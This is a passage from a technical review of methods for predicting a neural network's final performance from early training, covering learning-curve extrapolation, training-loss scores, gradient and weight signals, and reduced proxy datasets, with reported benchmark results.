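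They kept three of the 11 formulas, including the power law, and chose a range of likely values for each parameter. They drew random values from these ranges to generate 10 million artificial curves, and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to continue them. For each artificial curve, the transformer received the points up to a random epoch and learned to predict a probability distribution for the later ones. The resulting model, LC-PFN, can extend a real curve without being fitted to it. Its one-time training took about eight hours. Each forecast takes less than a tenth of a second, compared with over 100 seconds for the most accurate version of the sampling method that Domhan and colleagues used.

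Adriaensen and colleagues first tested LC-PFN on 10,000 new artificial curves, showing it between 10% and 80% of each. It assigned slightly higher probability to the true continuations than the sampling method did, even though both used the same prior. They then tested the methods on 5,000 real curves from each of four benchmarks, covering tables, images, text and protein sequences. For these curves, they reported the methods' rankings, not their average errors. LC-PFN ranked about level with the sampling method on LCBench and ahead of it on the other three benchmarks. But on NAS-Bench-201, the original 2015 version of the sampling method, which had a weaker prior, did best when only a small part of the curve was available.

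The final test was a search on 53 tasks, each with a budget equal to 20 full runs. The program could stop a run at any point from the second epoch onwards, using the same 5% rule as in 2015. Compared with training every candidate to the end, it was two to six times as fast on 45 tasks and up to twice as fast on five. It failed on the remaining three, all from NAS-Bench-201, probably because accuracy on this benchmark levels off and then climbs again, a shape the three formulas cannot produce.

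This approach is weak on very short curves because the forecast then depends mostly on the prior. After one epoch, LC-PFN in effect predicts how a typical artificial curve with that first score would continue. Two candidates with the same score get the same forecast, and both forecasts will be inaccurate if the prior gives too much weight to the wrong curve shapes. The search was also compared with baselines that are easy to beat, namely full training and a rule that stops a run when it has not improved for some time. In the comparison by Egele and colleagues, extrapolation methods of both kinds were overconfident and rarely beat training every candidate for a fixed number of epochs.

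### Curves from other runs

A hyperparameter search produces many learning curves on the same task, and similar configurations often have similar curves. *Learning Curve Prediction with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, Falkner and colleagues, 2017) uses this similarity to predict curves for configurations that have not yet started training. Its network takes a configuration's hyperparameters as input and predicts the curve's asymptote, the parameters and mixing weights of five curve formulas, and the noise level. Because the network is Bayesian, it keeps many plausible sets of its own weights, and how much their predictions differ indicates how uncertain a forecast is.

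They tested it on four collections of curves, ranging from 256 convolutional networks trained for 40 epochs to 1,024 image-generating models trained for 300. With no epochs observed, the mean squared error was 0.007 for the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.020 for fully connected networks on MNIST, which correspond to typical errors of about 8 and 14 accuracy points. Such predictions are useful for avoiding hopeless configurations but far too inaccurate for choosing among good ones. The model also had to learn from complete curves, 240 of them for the convolutional networks, so someone starting a new search would first have to train a set of networks to completion.

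In a second test, Klein and colleagues gave the models between 10% and 90% of each curve and used them to predict the final value. Using the last observed value as the prediction was hard to beat, because many configurations quickly came close to their final performance.

Using a learning curve's history, rather than only its latest point, seems to improve forecasts mainly when the run still has far to go. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, trained 1,560 small networks on artificial regression tasks for up to 240 epochs and compared several forecasts of the final test error. The best forecaster was trained on 1,000 runs on other kinds of task and used the whole curve so far. After 12 epochs, its average error was 0.474 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.680 for taking the current validation error as the forecast. After 48 epochs,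 the two were almost equal, at 0.316 and 0.319. After only one epoch, however, a forecaster would have hardly any history to use.

Klein and colleagues' network must be retrained before it can use a new run's first points. Gargiani, Klein and colleagues (2019) avoided this in *Probabilistic Rollouts for Learning Curve Extrapolation Across Hyperparameter Settings* with a model that predicts one epoch at a time and feeds each prediction back in as the next input. They trained 5,000 configurations for 50 epochs on each of four datasets and fitted the model to three quarters of the curves. On the remaining curves, forecasts improved as the observed epochs increased from 4 to 32. A simpler version based on decision trees was much less accurate with only a few points.

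Wistuba and Pedapati went further and used curves from other datasets. They also predicted only whether a new candidate would beat the current best, not its final accuracy. Their model, LCRankNet, gives each candidate a score f based on its partial curve, its architecture and the dataset. The predicted probability that candidate i will beat candidate j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(fᵢ − fⱼ)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The program stops a run whose probability of beating the current best falls below 0.45.

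For training data, they ran 200 image networks for 100 epochs on each of five datasets. To test on one dataset, they trained on the curves from the other four. Each test was a search through 200 architectures, with a decision every third epoch. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, was the hardest dataset because many of the networks trained on it had nearly the same error.

| Method | CIFAR-10: regret, points | CIFAR-10: GPU-hours | SVHN: regret, points | SVHN: GPU-hours |
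|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 0.00 | 1,023 | 0.00 | 1,485 |
| Formula fitting (Domhan and colleagues) | 0.56 | 346 | 0.28 | 471 |
| Hyperband | 0.22 | 106 | 0.00 | 156 |
| Successive halving | 0.62 | 62 | 0.28 | 88 |
| LCRankNet | 0.22 | 20 | 0.10 | 74 |

LCRankNet used the least computing time on all five datasets. The differences in regret are small, and the results table does not show how much they would vary between searches. The reported times also exclude the earlier runs that the method learns from. Judging by how long full training takes on the other four datasets, the 800 runs behind the CIFAR-10 result would have taken roughly 4,800 GPU-hours. The method is therefore useful to a laboratory that has already stored such learning curves, but producing them for a single search is not worthwhile. Wistuba and Pedapati did not include a one-epoch baseline.

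One rival method in the tests had by far the smallest squared error, but its rankings were erratic because many candidates had such similar forecasts that tiny changes could reorder them.

Some recent models combine a prior with the other curves in a search. FT-PFN, a successor to LC-PFN, takes in the hyperparameters and partial curves of all the runs so far. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) extended FT-PFN's artificial training curves to include runs that collapse, runs that recover, and noise with occasional large outliers. On 86 image tasks with 33 hyperparameters, ICICLE's average regret was 0.103, on a scale from 0 for the best available result to 1 for the worst. Quick-Tune, which had learned from related tasks, averaged 0.133. On three other benchmarks, ICICLE did about as well as FT-PFN with less than a tenth of the parameters. These results are for whole searches,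 in which the program can pause a run and return to it later, so they do not show how accurate a forecast is after one epoch.

A narrower prior can help with the tasks it suits. *Tune My Adam, Please!* (2025) describes a version for tuning Adam, a common training algorithm. This version forecast curves more accurately than competing models. In searches on unfamiliar tasks, it did better than FT-PFN at first but worse as the budget grew.

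### The network's architecture

The architecture is known before training starts, so it can supplement a short curve. When Wistuba and Pedapati tested the parts of LCRankNet separately, a version that used only the architecture ranked candidates very well when little or none of the curve was available. A version that used only the curve ranked them poorly at first and improved as more of the curve became available. Using both worked better than using either alone.

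Ding, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Architecture-Aware Learning Curve Extrapolation via Graph Ordinary Differential Equation*, built the architecture into the forecast itself. Their model, LC-GODE, represents a network as a graph, a set of points joined by links. For image networks, the points are intermediate results and the links are operations such as convolutions. One part of the model condenses the graph into a list of numbers, g. Another condenses the first 10 epochs of the curve into a starting state, z. A differential equation then describes how the state changes during the rest of training:

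dz/dt = f(z, g)

The model learns the function f from complete curves. To make a forecast, it solves the equation forward in time and converts the state at each later epoch into an accuracy. It can give different forecasts for two networks whose curves match over the first 10 epochs if their architectures differ.

Ding and colleagues used 550 training runs on each of two tables of data, Car and Segment, and 5,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-201 on each of two image datasets. Every run lasted 200 epochs. They kept back 20% to 25% of the runs for testing and measured the root mean squared error over epochs 11 to 200, a typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones. In accuracy points, the errors were:

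| Task | Bayesian neural network | LC-PFN | Differential equation without architecture | LC-GODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 35.9 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Segment | 46.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.6 | 13.3 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.7 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 6.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both models learned from the same curves. Adding the architecture cut the error by 20% to 31%. Comparisons with LC-PFN are less fair because it learned only from artificial curves, while LC-GODE learned from thousands of complete runs on the same image dataset used in the comparison.

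Choosing a network by predicted accuracy worked well on CIFAR-10, despite an error of 5.6 points. Of 1,250 test architectures, the one with the highest forecast was actually the second best, 0.04 points behind the best. When the model did not receive the architecture as input, its top-ranked network was the tenth best. The large error may have mattered little because errors shared by all the forecasts do not affect their order. Forecasts of test loss were a less reliable guide. On CIFAR-100, choosing by predicted accuracy found the best architecture, while choosing by predicted loss found the 137th. Ding and colleagues did not report how well choosing by accuracy at epoch 10 would have done, so it is unclear how much of this success required a forecast.

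### Loss curves within the first epoch

Egele and colleagues suggest recording the training loss on every batch, which requires no extra computation and turns an epoch of 98 steps into a curve of 98 points.

The closest test so far comes from language models, which are usually trained on each piece of text only once, so all of training is a single epoch. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's training loss by its final loss and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. Models of very different sizes followed nearly the same curve when they had the same learning-rate schedule, the same amount of text per model parameter, and the same share of training over which the optimizer in effect averages its updates. That share depends on the learning rate, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), batch size and amount of text.

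A small model's learning curve can therefore be used to estimate the rest of a large model's curve. Suppose that after 30% of training, a small model's loss is 1.15 times its final value. If a large model with matching settings has a loss of 2.76 at that stage, its forecast final loss is 2.76 / 1.15 = 2.40. In practice, Bergsma and colleagues aligned the whole observed part of the curve instead of a single point.

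Bergsma and colleagues used this to choose the weight decay for two larger models, predicting the curve shapes from runs of a model with 111 million parameters. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, they could stop after 30% of training and still choose a setting almost as good as the best one. For a model with 3.3 billion, 10% was enough. Choosing the setting with the lowest unadjusted loss at the stopping point worked early on for the 3.3-billion model but failed for the 1.7-billion one, and such losses can mislead because curves cross. The order of the runs also changed during training when they varied the batch size and left the weight decay alone, but it held when they adjusted the weight decay to keep the averaging period constant. With that adjustment, 25% of training was enough to identify the best batch size.

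These results do not carry over easily to the first epoch of a long image run. One epoch out of 100 is 1% of training, much less than the 10% to 30% that Bergsma and colleagues used. When they measured how well their predicted shapes fitted, they left out the first 20% of training because losses are noisy while the learning rate is warming up. They also averaged the losses over 100 steps, which would reduce a 98-step epoch to about one point.

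Repeated data also makes the curve harder to extend. During the first epoch, every batch is new to the network, so its loss is a reasonable measure of performance on unseen examples. From the second epoch onwards, the network is trained on the same examples again and can begin to memorize them. The first epoch's loss curve therefore doesn't show how much a configuration will overfit, which often distinguishes good candidates at the end of training.

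No comparable test on image networks trained for many epochs seems to have appeared by December 2026, so it is still unclear whether batch losses can improve the ranking of good candidates. Naik and colleagues pursue the same goal by adding measurements of the gradients and weights to the early losses.

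## Predicting a run's result from its loss, gradients and weights

Besides validation accuracy, early training produces a loss and a set of gradients for every batch, and the weights move steadily away from their random starting values. Recording these takes little extra compute because training calculates them anyway. The simplest predictor based on them is a running total of the training loss. More elaborate predictors are statistical models fitted to records of earlier runs.

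### The summed training loss

Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Train Loss*, proposed ranking network designs by the sum of their training losses so far. With B batches in an epoch, the sum after T epochs is

S(T) = Σₜ (1/B) Σᵢ ℓ(t, i)

where t runs from 1 to T, i runs from 1 to B, and ℓ(t, i) is the loss on batch i of epoch t, before the network updates its weights on that batch. A lower sum is better. The sum is roughly the area under the training-loss curve, so if two networks end an epoch with the same loss, the one whose loss fell sooner gets the better score.

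The reason for expecting fast learners to generalise well comes from Bayesian statistics. A standard way to compare models there is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the whole dataset D before learning from any of it. Its logarithm splits into a sum over the pieces of data:

log P(D) = Σᵢ log P(Dᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how well the model predicts the next piece of data after learning from the earlier ones. A model does well if what it learns from one part of the data helps it predict the rest. Ru and colleagues argue that the training loss measures something similar, since it falls quickly when updates made on one batch also reduce the loss on later batches. They showed the connection for a simple Bayesian linear model, but offer it only as a plausible analogy for ordinary neural networks. The analogy fits the first epoch best, because the formula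 uses each piece of data only once.

They tested the idea on 5,000 random designs from NAS-Bench-201, each trained for 200 epochs. The score's rank correlation with final test accuracy reached 0.95 within 50 epochs. On all three image datasets, a version of the score beat early validation accuracy at every point before epoch 100, and validation accuracy matched it only at around epoch 150. The paper plots this comparison but doesn't give figures for validation accuracy. As a rough guide, Dong and Yang found a correlation of 0.794 at epoch 100 on CIFAR-10, though with final validation accuracy instead of test accuracy.

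The version that did best in these tests used only the losses from the latest epoch. This slightly weakens the original argument, because the average loss over the latest epoch mostly measures how far training has progressed rather than how fast. After one epoch, the two versions are identical.

The evidence for using the training-loss score that early is weak. In a revised version of the paper, scores calculated from untrained networks ranked designs better than it did until training had lasted six or seven epochs. In random searches, Ru and colleagues found only slightly better designs using the training-loss score after ten epochs than using validation accuracy at the same point.

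Part of the benefit may come from averaging over many batches. In another experiment, designs inherited weights from one large trained network and trained for 100 more batches. With one method of training the large network, the training-loss score had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the accuracy of the same designs trained from scratch, compared with 0.44 for validation accuracy. With a second method, the summed training loss and the summed validation loss both reached 0.84, while validation accuracy reached 0.56.

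All the designs in NAS-Bench-201 also train with the same hyperparameters, which makes their training losses comparable. Dropout and harder training images both raise the training loss, whether or not the network generalises better. Guan and colleagues' mixed results are consistent with this, since training loss lost its advantage in longer runs on LCBench, where hyperparameters vary. Training loss is therefore a reasonable score for comparing architectures trained with the same recipe, but a risky one for comparing recipes.

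### Fitting a predictor to earlier runs

Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction*, used regression to predict a model's final accuracy from its validation accuracies so far, its hyperparameters, and features of its architecture, such as depth and number of parameters. The method made a search guided by a reinforcement-learning agent three to six times as fast, and Hyperband twice as fast.

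Such a predictor needs finished runs to learn from. Baker and colleagues used about 100 fully trained networks. When Ru and colleagues tested the method on NAS-Bench-201, they trained it on 200 networks, and it was competitive but still did worse than their training-loss score before epoch 100. Training those 200 networks for 200 epochs each would take 40,000 epochs, enough to screen 40,000 other candidates for one epoch each. The method therefore makes most sense for someone who already has records of finished runs.

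Some of the accuracy of these predictors has nothing to do with early training. Hakim (2022), in *NAAP-440 Dataset and Baseline for Neural Architecture Accuracy Prediction*, trained 440 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs with identical settings. Hakim fitted predictors to 400 of them and tested the predictors on the other 40, which form 780 pairs. The table gives the number of pairs that a random forest, an average of many decision trees, put in the wrong order:

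| Epochs observed | Early curve only | Architecture, plus any early curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 48 |
| 3 | 110 | 32 |
| 6 | 95 | 25 |
| 9 | 78 | 25 |

Before any training, the numbers of parameters and stages in the network were enough to order 94% of pairs correctly. Nine epochs of the curve without those two numbers did worse. Using the curve and the numbers together raised the share to 97%.

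These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Hakim sorted all 440 networks by accuracy and took the middle one from each group of 11 for testing, so the test set contains fewer near-ties than a random sample would. The early curves also included accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 test images used for the final score. The learning rate fell sharply and restarted every three epochs, so a reading at epoch three, six or nine came at the end of a short schedule. Hakim did not report results after one epoch, when the learning rate was still at its highest.

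### Adding gradients and weights

Naik and colleagues extended this approach by adding measurements of the gradients and weights. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network and a simple fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. For each of the six combinations of network and dataset, they planned 4,000 runs of 15 epochs. The runs differed in learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether the network used batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers.

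The first batch of configurations covered wide ranges. The researchers used its results to estimate each configuration's chance of failure, then drew about half of the second batch from configurations whose chance was near 50%. A run counted as a failure if its loss became numerically invalid or it finished below a fixed accuracy, such as 45% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Before developing any predictors, the researchers set aside 20% of the configurations in each setting and used them only for the final test.

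Each run recorded its training loss and training accuracy, along with two less common measurements. The first is the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how consistently different batches push each weight in the same direction. The program picks up to 200,000 weights at random before training. In every epoch, it records their gradients on the first 40 batches, or on all the batches if there are fewer. It then calculates

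SNR = (1/N) Σᵢ |mean(gᵢ)| / (std(gᵢ) + 10⁻⁸)

where N is the number of chosen weights, gᵢ is the list of gradients for weight i, and std is the standard deviation. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. If the gradients for one weight on four batches are 3, 1, 2 and 2, their mean is 2, their standard deviation is about 0.7 and the ratio is 2.8. If they are 3, −1, 2 and −2, the mean is only 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.1 and the ratio is 0.24.

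The second measurement is weight-norm growth, the relative change in the overall size of the weights since the start of training:

growth = (‖θₑ‖ − ‖θ₀‖) / (‖θ₀‖ + 10⁻⁸)

Here θ₀ and θₑ are the weights before training and after epoch e, and ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If ‖θ‖ goes from 50 to 60, the growth is 0.2. Unusually fast growth can be a sign of unstable training.

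The main predictor was a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees fitted one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It used a run's hyperparameters and early measurements, without comparing the run with others. It could therefore warn about a single job, which successive halving cannot do.

On the configurations set aside for testing, the forecasts of final accuracy had these errors:

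| Network and dataset | R², one epoch | R², five epochs | Mean absolute error, one epoch | Mean absolute error, five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.941 | 0.964 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.956 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.974 | 0.990 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18, Fashion-MNIST | 0.844 | 0.923 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.877 | 0.948 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
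| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.915 | 0.982 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

Most of the prediction accuracy came from the first epoch. In repeated tests on the development data for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gradient-boosted trees and a random forest both reached an R² of about 0.94 to 0.95 after one epoch. A linear model reached only 0.80, so a large part of the relationship is nonlinear.

The one-epoch forecast effectively uses only eight numbers, four readings and four hyperparameters. The program summarises each measurement in ten ways, including its slope, minimum and maximum, but with a single reading, each summary is either zero or equal to that reading. With these eight numbers, the predictor placed between 93% and 97% of runs in the correct half of their group.

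### How much the extra signals help

Naik and colleagues tested how much gradient and weight measurements improve predictions by comparing two predictors on identical splits of the development data. One used only the loss and accuracy curves, and the other added signal-to-noise ratio and weight-norm growth. Neither used the hyperparameters. After five epochs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the added measurements raised R² by 0.060 and cut the mean error by 2.6 points. For the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, they raised R² by only 0.005. The improvement was statistically significant in every setting, but in some it was too small to be useful.

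Adding the four hyperparameters to the curves helped more, cutting the mean error for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from about 7.5 points to 4.0. Recording hyperparameters takes almost no effort, so gradient and weight signals matter in practice only if they improve a predictor that already includes hyperparameters. Naik and colleagues say they do, citing the controlled comparison, but that comparison left hyperparameters out. With everything included, the error on the final test was 3.2 points, which suggests a further gain of less than one point. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of runs.

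The comparisons also apply only to predictions made after five epochs. The most important single input at that stage was the change in training accuracy since the first epoch, which cannot be measured after only one epoch. Gradient and weight signals might matter more without it, but the study did not test this. It also did not report how well a simple ranking by training accuracy would have done, so it is unclear how much the fitted predictor improves on ordinary screening.

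### Using a predictor on a different network or dataset

A fitted predictor is most useful if it works on new problems without hundreds of new training runs. Naik and colleagues tested this by applying each predictor unchanged to the other five settings. For predictors transferred between ResNet-18 and the small convolutional network on the same dataset, rank correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.97.

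Results for the fully connected network depended on the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a predictor trained on any of the three networks worked well on the other two. On CIFAR-10, the predictor trained on ResNet-18 had a rank correlation of only 0.60 on the fully connected network, while the predictor trained on the fully connected network reached 0.86 on ResNet-18. The cause is unconfirmed, but the fully connected network reaches much lower accuracy than ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so measurements that indicate a mediocre ResNet-18 run may indicate a good run of the fully connected network.

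Moving to another dataset caused much larger errors. The predictor for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 missed final accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 31.3 points on average, about eight times the error of a predictor fitted to Fashion-MNIST. Much of this error arose because accuracies were higher on Fashion-MNIST, where the median run finished at 88.6%, compared with 66.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding a constant to every forecast could correct some of the error, but it would not change the order of the runs, and the rank correlation between predicted and final accuracy was only 0.52. It was 0.83 when a predictor fitted to Fashion-MNIST was applied to CIFAR-10. Anyone reusing a predictor on a new problem would need some finished runs from that problem to check how well it ranks them.

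### Choosing among good runs

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the forecasts of final accuracy had an R² of 0.96 and a mean error of 3.2 points. The R² is so high because the final accuracies varied widely. The root mean squared error was 5.7 points, which together with the R² implies that the final accuracies had a standard deviation of about 30 points.

Now suppose that the same root mean squared error applied to a group of good runs whose final accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points. R² within that group would be

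1 − (5.7 / 3)² ≈ −2.6

which is far worse than predicting the group's average for every run. To reach an R² of 0.9 in that group, the error would have to be below one point. The real error among good runs is probably smaller than 5.7 points, because the largest misses came from runs that failed or nearly failed. But Naik and colleagues did not report errors or rankings for the best runs separately, so their results do not show that the predictor can choose between them.

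Predicting whether a run will finish in the upper half does not solve this problem either. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the upper half begins at about 67% accuracy, while a well-tuned run reaches roughly 90%. A run the classifier correctly places in the upper half may still finish more than 20 points below the best.

### Failures that start late

The predictor is better suited to warning about failures, though it misses some. In the final test for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 289 runs were still going after five epochs but later failed. The classifier missed 19 of them. Most of the 19 had looked moderately good for five epochs. Some then levelled off just below the required accuracy, and others collapsed to chance accuracy. After one epoch, the classifier missed about 27.

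False alarms also matter if a program stops runs automatically. Judging by the published precision, after five epochs the classifier wrongly flagged about 12 of the 493 runs that went on to succeed. Naik and colleagues recommend that a person review each warning before stopping a run. They also warn that their collection has unusually many borderline runs, so error rates in an ordinary search could be quite different.

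The study's design may have made early prediction easier than it would be in other settings. One epoch is about 7% of a 15-epoch run but only 0.5% of a 200-epoch run. The researchers did not test longer training, other optimizers or different learning-rate schedules, so the one-epoch result may not hold for a long run whose learning rate falls near the end.

The final test may also have been too similar to the development data. The second batch of configurations put many runs into a small region of a space with only four hyperparameters, so many test configurations probably had close neighbours among the runs used for fitting. A predictor can then do well partly by reproducing the results of similar configurations. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from a real early signal in the training measurements.

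They also trained each configuration with only one random seed, so they could not measure how much of the error came from chance. By accident, they had two records of the same 200 ResNet-18 runs on Fashion-MNIST, and the measurements differed in 160 cases, which suggests that chance variation was common. They attribute the differences to graphics processors, which can give slightly different results when repeating a calculation. The differences were most common near the border between success and failure, where the predictor also made many of its largest errors. The researchers removed the second set of records instead of using it to estimate the variation.

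### Singular values and weight statistics

Another internal signal is how a layer's outputs vary. The outputs of a layer with 512 units can vary in up to 512 independent directions, and singular values measure how much they vary in each. As a network learns, a few directions tend to dominate. *Predicting the success of Gradient Descent for a particular Dataset-Architecture-Initialization (DAI)* predicts a run's result from how strongly these directions dominate, how that changes from epoch to epoch, and the current validation accuracy.

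The researchers tested the combined score mostly on artificial data, with two classes of points on spheres of slightly different sizes. Across 120 sets of starting weights, the score at epoch 10 of 100 had a rank correlation of 0.707 with final accuracy, compared with 0.685 for validation accuracy alone. By epoch 30, the combined score was slightly worse, at 0.872 compared with 0.878. The singular values without validation accuracy had a correlation of only 0.404 at epoch 10.

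The combined score was more helpful in a second group of 137 runs, which trained a smaller network from different starting weights. Of these runs, 34 reached a final accuracy above 65%. At epoch 10, the combined score identified 25 of the 34 and validation accuracy identified 18, both without false alarms. But the researchers chose several of the score's constants by hand, and someone using it on another kind of network might have to choose them again, since the singular-value measurements had a different range in convolutional networks.

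The evidence for predicting results from weight statistics is weaker. Ockerman, Wu and Stewart (2022), in *A Case for Dataset Specific Profiling*, trained an image network with 35 configurations to recognise leaf damage in crops. They saved the weights after each of 75 epochs and recorded the mean, variance and percentiles for every layer. They reported that a predictor fitted to 31 configurations was 80.61% accurate on the other four when it used weights from the first four epochs, and 81.33% accurate when it used all 75.

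Ockerman and colleagues interpret the small difference as a sign that early weights are almost as informative as late ones. But the difference would also be small if the predictor gained little from the weights at any stage and mostly predicted a typical final accuracy. They did not compare the predictor with a constant forecast, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Four test configurations are also too few to show whether the method can rank new candidates. A shorter paper, *A Reflection on AI Model Selection for Digital Agriculture Image Datasets*, reports the same experiment, so it adds no independent evidence.

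### Signals that need the whole run

*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, defines a performance predictor as any function that predicts the accuracy or relative accuracy of architectures without fully training them. Some published signals correlate strongly with final accuracy but do not meet this definition. The following table lists when each signal first becomes available, as its authors measured it:

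| Signal | First available |
|---|---|
| Gradient signal-to-noise ratio | After up to 40 batches of the first epoch |
| Average training loss, weight-norm growth | End of the first epoch |
| Change in training accuracy | End of the second epoch |
| Change in singular values | End of the second epoch at the earliest; tested from epoch 10 |
| Number of transitions in class separation | End of training |
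| Final gap between training and test accuracy | End of training |

The transition count comes from *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026). Jithendrakumar fine-tuned three sizes of ImageNet-pretrained ResNet on smaller image datasets, in 75 runs of 50 epochs each. Every five epochs, Jithendrakumar measured how well each part of the network separated the classes, and counted a transition whenever the separation in any part changed by more than 5% of its starting value. Runs with more transitions tended to finish with lower test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.84 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on CIFAR-100.

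The count covers all 50 epochs, so by the time it is complete, the researcher can measure the final accuracy directly. After one epoch, the count would be zero for every run, because the program would not yet have two measurements to compare.

Most of the correlation also reflects differences between the three networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 0.7 transitions and 85.5% accuracy, while ResNet-101 averaged 8.7 transitions and 74.0%. When Jithendrakumar compared only runs of the same network, the correlation was 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and −0.26 on CIFAR-100, and neither was statistically significant. A different analysis left a significant correlation of −0.69 on CIFAR-100, but that result comes from only 15 runs and depends on the assumption that accuracy changes linearly with the number of layers. The number of layers, which is known before training starts, had a correlation of −0.93 with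 accuracy on CIFAR-10 by itself.

Jithendrakumar also examined the gap between training and test accuracy at the last epoch. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, training accuracy was close to 100% in every run, so the gap was almost exactly 100 minus the test accuracy, which made the correlation between the two −1.00. On the other datasets, the direction of the correlation varied, and a larger gap went with higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lower test accuracy on CIFAR-100.

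Weight statistics can have the same problem. Ockerman and colleagues cite *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (Unterthiner et al., 2020), which predicted test accuracy with an R² above 0.98. That predictor used the weights of fully trained networks, so it estimates a finished network's accuracy without running it on test data. The result doesn't show how well the same statistics would predict final accuracy after one epoch.

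## Judging reduced training datasets early

Training on less data also reduces the compute a trial needs. A reduced dataset may be a random sample, a pruned set that leaves out the examples judged least useful, or a distilled set of a few artificial examples designed for fast training. Many authors call a chosen subset a coreset, though *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) reserves the term for subsets with a proven limit on how much they misrepresent the full dataset.

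Researchers use quick scores on reduced datasets to choose either a training configuration or the subset itself. Someone with 200 configurations may train each on the same 5,000 images to predict which would do best on all 50,000. Someone with one configuration and 200 different subsets of 5,000 images may train on each subset for one epoch to predict which would produce the best network after full training. Success at choosing configurations does not imply success at choosing subsets, because a subset that produces a poor network can still give the right ranking of configurations, as long as it lowers their performance by about the same amount.

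### Ranking configurations on a reduced dataset

Shleifer and Prokop (2019), in *Proxy Datasets for Training Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested several reduced datasets as substitutes for the full one. They used two photograph collections with ten classes each: Imagenette, whose classes are easy to tell apart, and Imagewoof, whose classes are all dog breeds. On each collection, they trained 36 configurations for 20 epochs on all the training data, then trained the same configurations on reduced versions. Each configuration differed from a default in one setting, such as the learning rate, the optimizer or the depth of the network.

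To sort the examples by difficulty, they trained the default network on the full dataset and measured its loss on each one. Examples with a low loss counted as easy. The table gives the cost of each cheap test as a share of a full run, the share of variance in the full results that it explained (r²), and Spearman's coefficient among the better configurations only:

| Cheap test | Cost | r² | Spearman, better configurations |
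|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% of examples | 13% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Random 10% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Hardest 10% | 17% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| All data, one epoch | 5% | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| All data, five epochs | 26% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Easiest 50% | 56% | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Random 50% | 53% | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Hardest 50% | 56% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| All data, ten epochs | 51% | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The easiest 10% of examples explained 81% of the variance, much more than the hardest 10%. The figure for the hardest 10% is 20% in the paper's text but 36% in its results table. The 20% may be an error, since it is also the table's figure for one epoch on all the data.

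However, Shleifer and Prokop trained for 20 epochs on each subset, so a run on 10% of the data made about twice as many updates as one epoch on the full dataset. A run on the easiest 10% took two and a half times as long as that epoch. Five epochs on all the data is a fairer comparison. It took twice as long as the easy subset and explained less of the variance. Finding the easy examples also takes a full training run. Including that run, testing 36 configurations on the easy subset would take about as long as 5.6 full runs, compared with 9.3 for five epochs on all the data and 1.9 for one epoch.

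Restricting the data to fewer classes also worked fairly well, and doesn't require a trained network. r² was 0.96 with all the examples from five of the ten classes and 0.89 with all those from the other five. The second figure is only slightly above the 0.87 for a random half of the data, so the benefit depends on which classes remain.

All these figures are rough because the validation set had only 500 images. The standard error is about 1.2 points at 92% accuracy and 1.8 at 80%. The best configuration beat the default by only 0.6 points on Imagenette and 1.7 on Imagewoof, so it may have won by luck. In most of the tests, the runs on reduced and full datasets were also scored on the same 500 images, which could make a lucky configuration look good in both and raise the correlation. The Spearman coefficients are erratic too. The coefficient was 0.85 for the easiest 10% but 0.60 for the easiest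 25%, and it is hard to see why more data of the same kind would make the ranking so much worse. Shleifer and Prokop also tried to measure regret, but found it too unstable to use.

They also compared pairs of randomly chosen runs on the full dataset. The run with the higher validation accuracy after one epoch finished ahead 72% of the time, compared with 81% for the leader after ten epochs and 96% for the leader after 15. These early accuracies come from partway through the 20-epoch runs, whereas the r² of 0.20 comes from separate shortened runs. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), a study of data augmentation, points out that an early score from the same run shares its starting weights, data order and schedule with the final result, so the two agree more closely than they would if the early score came from an independent short run.

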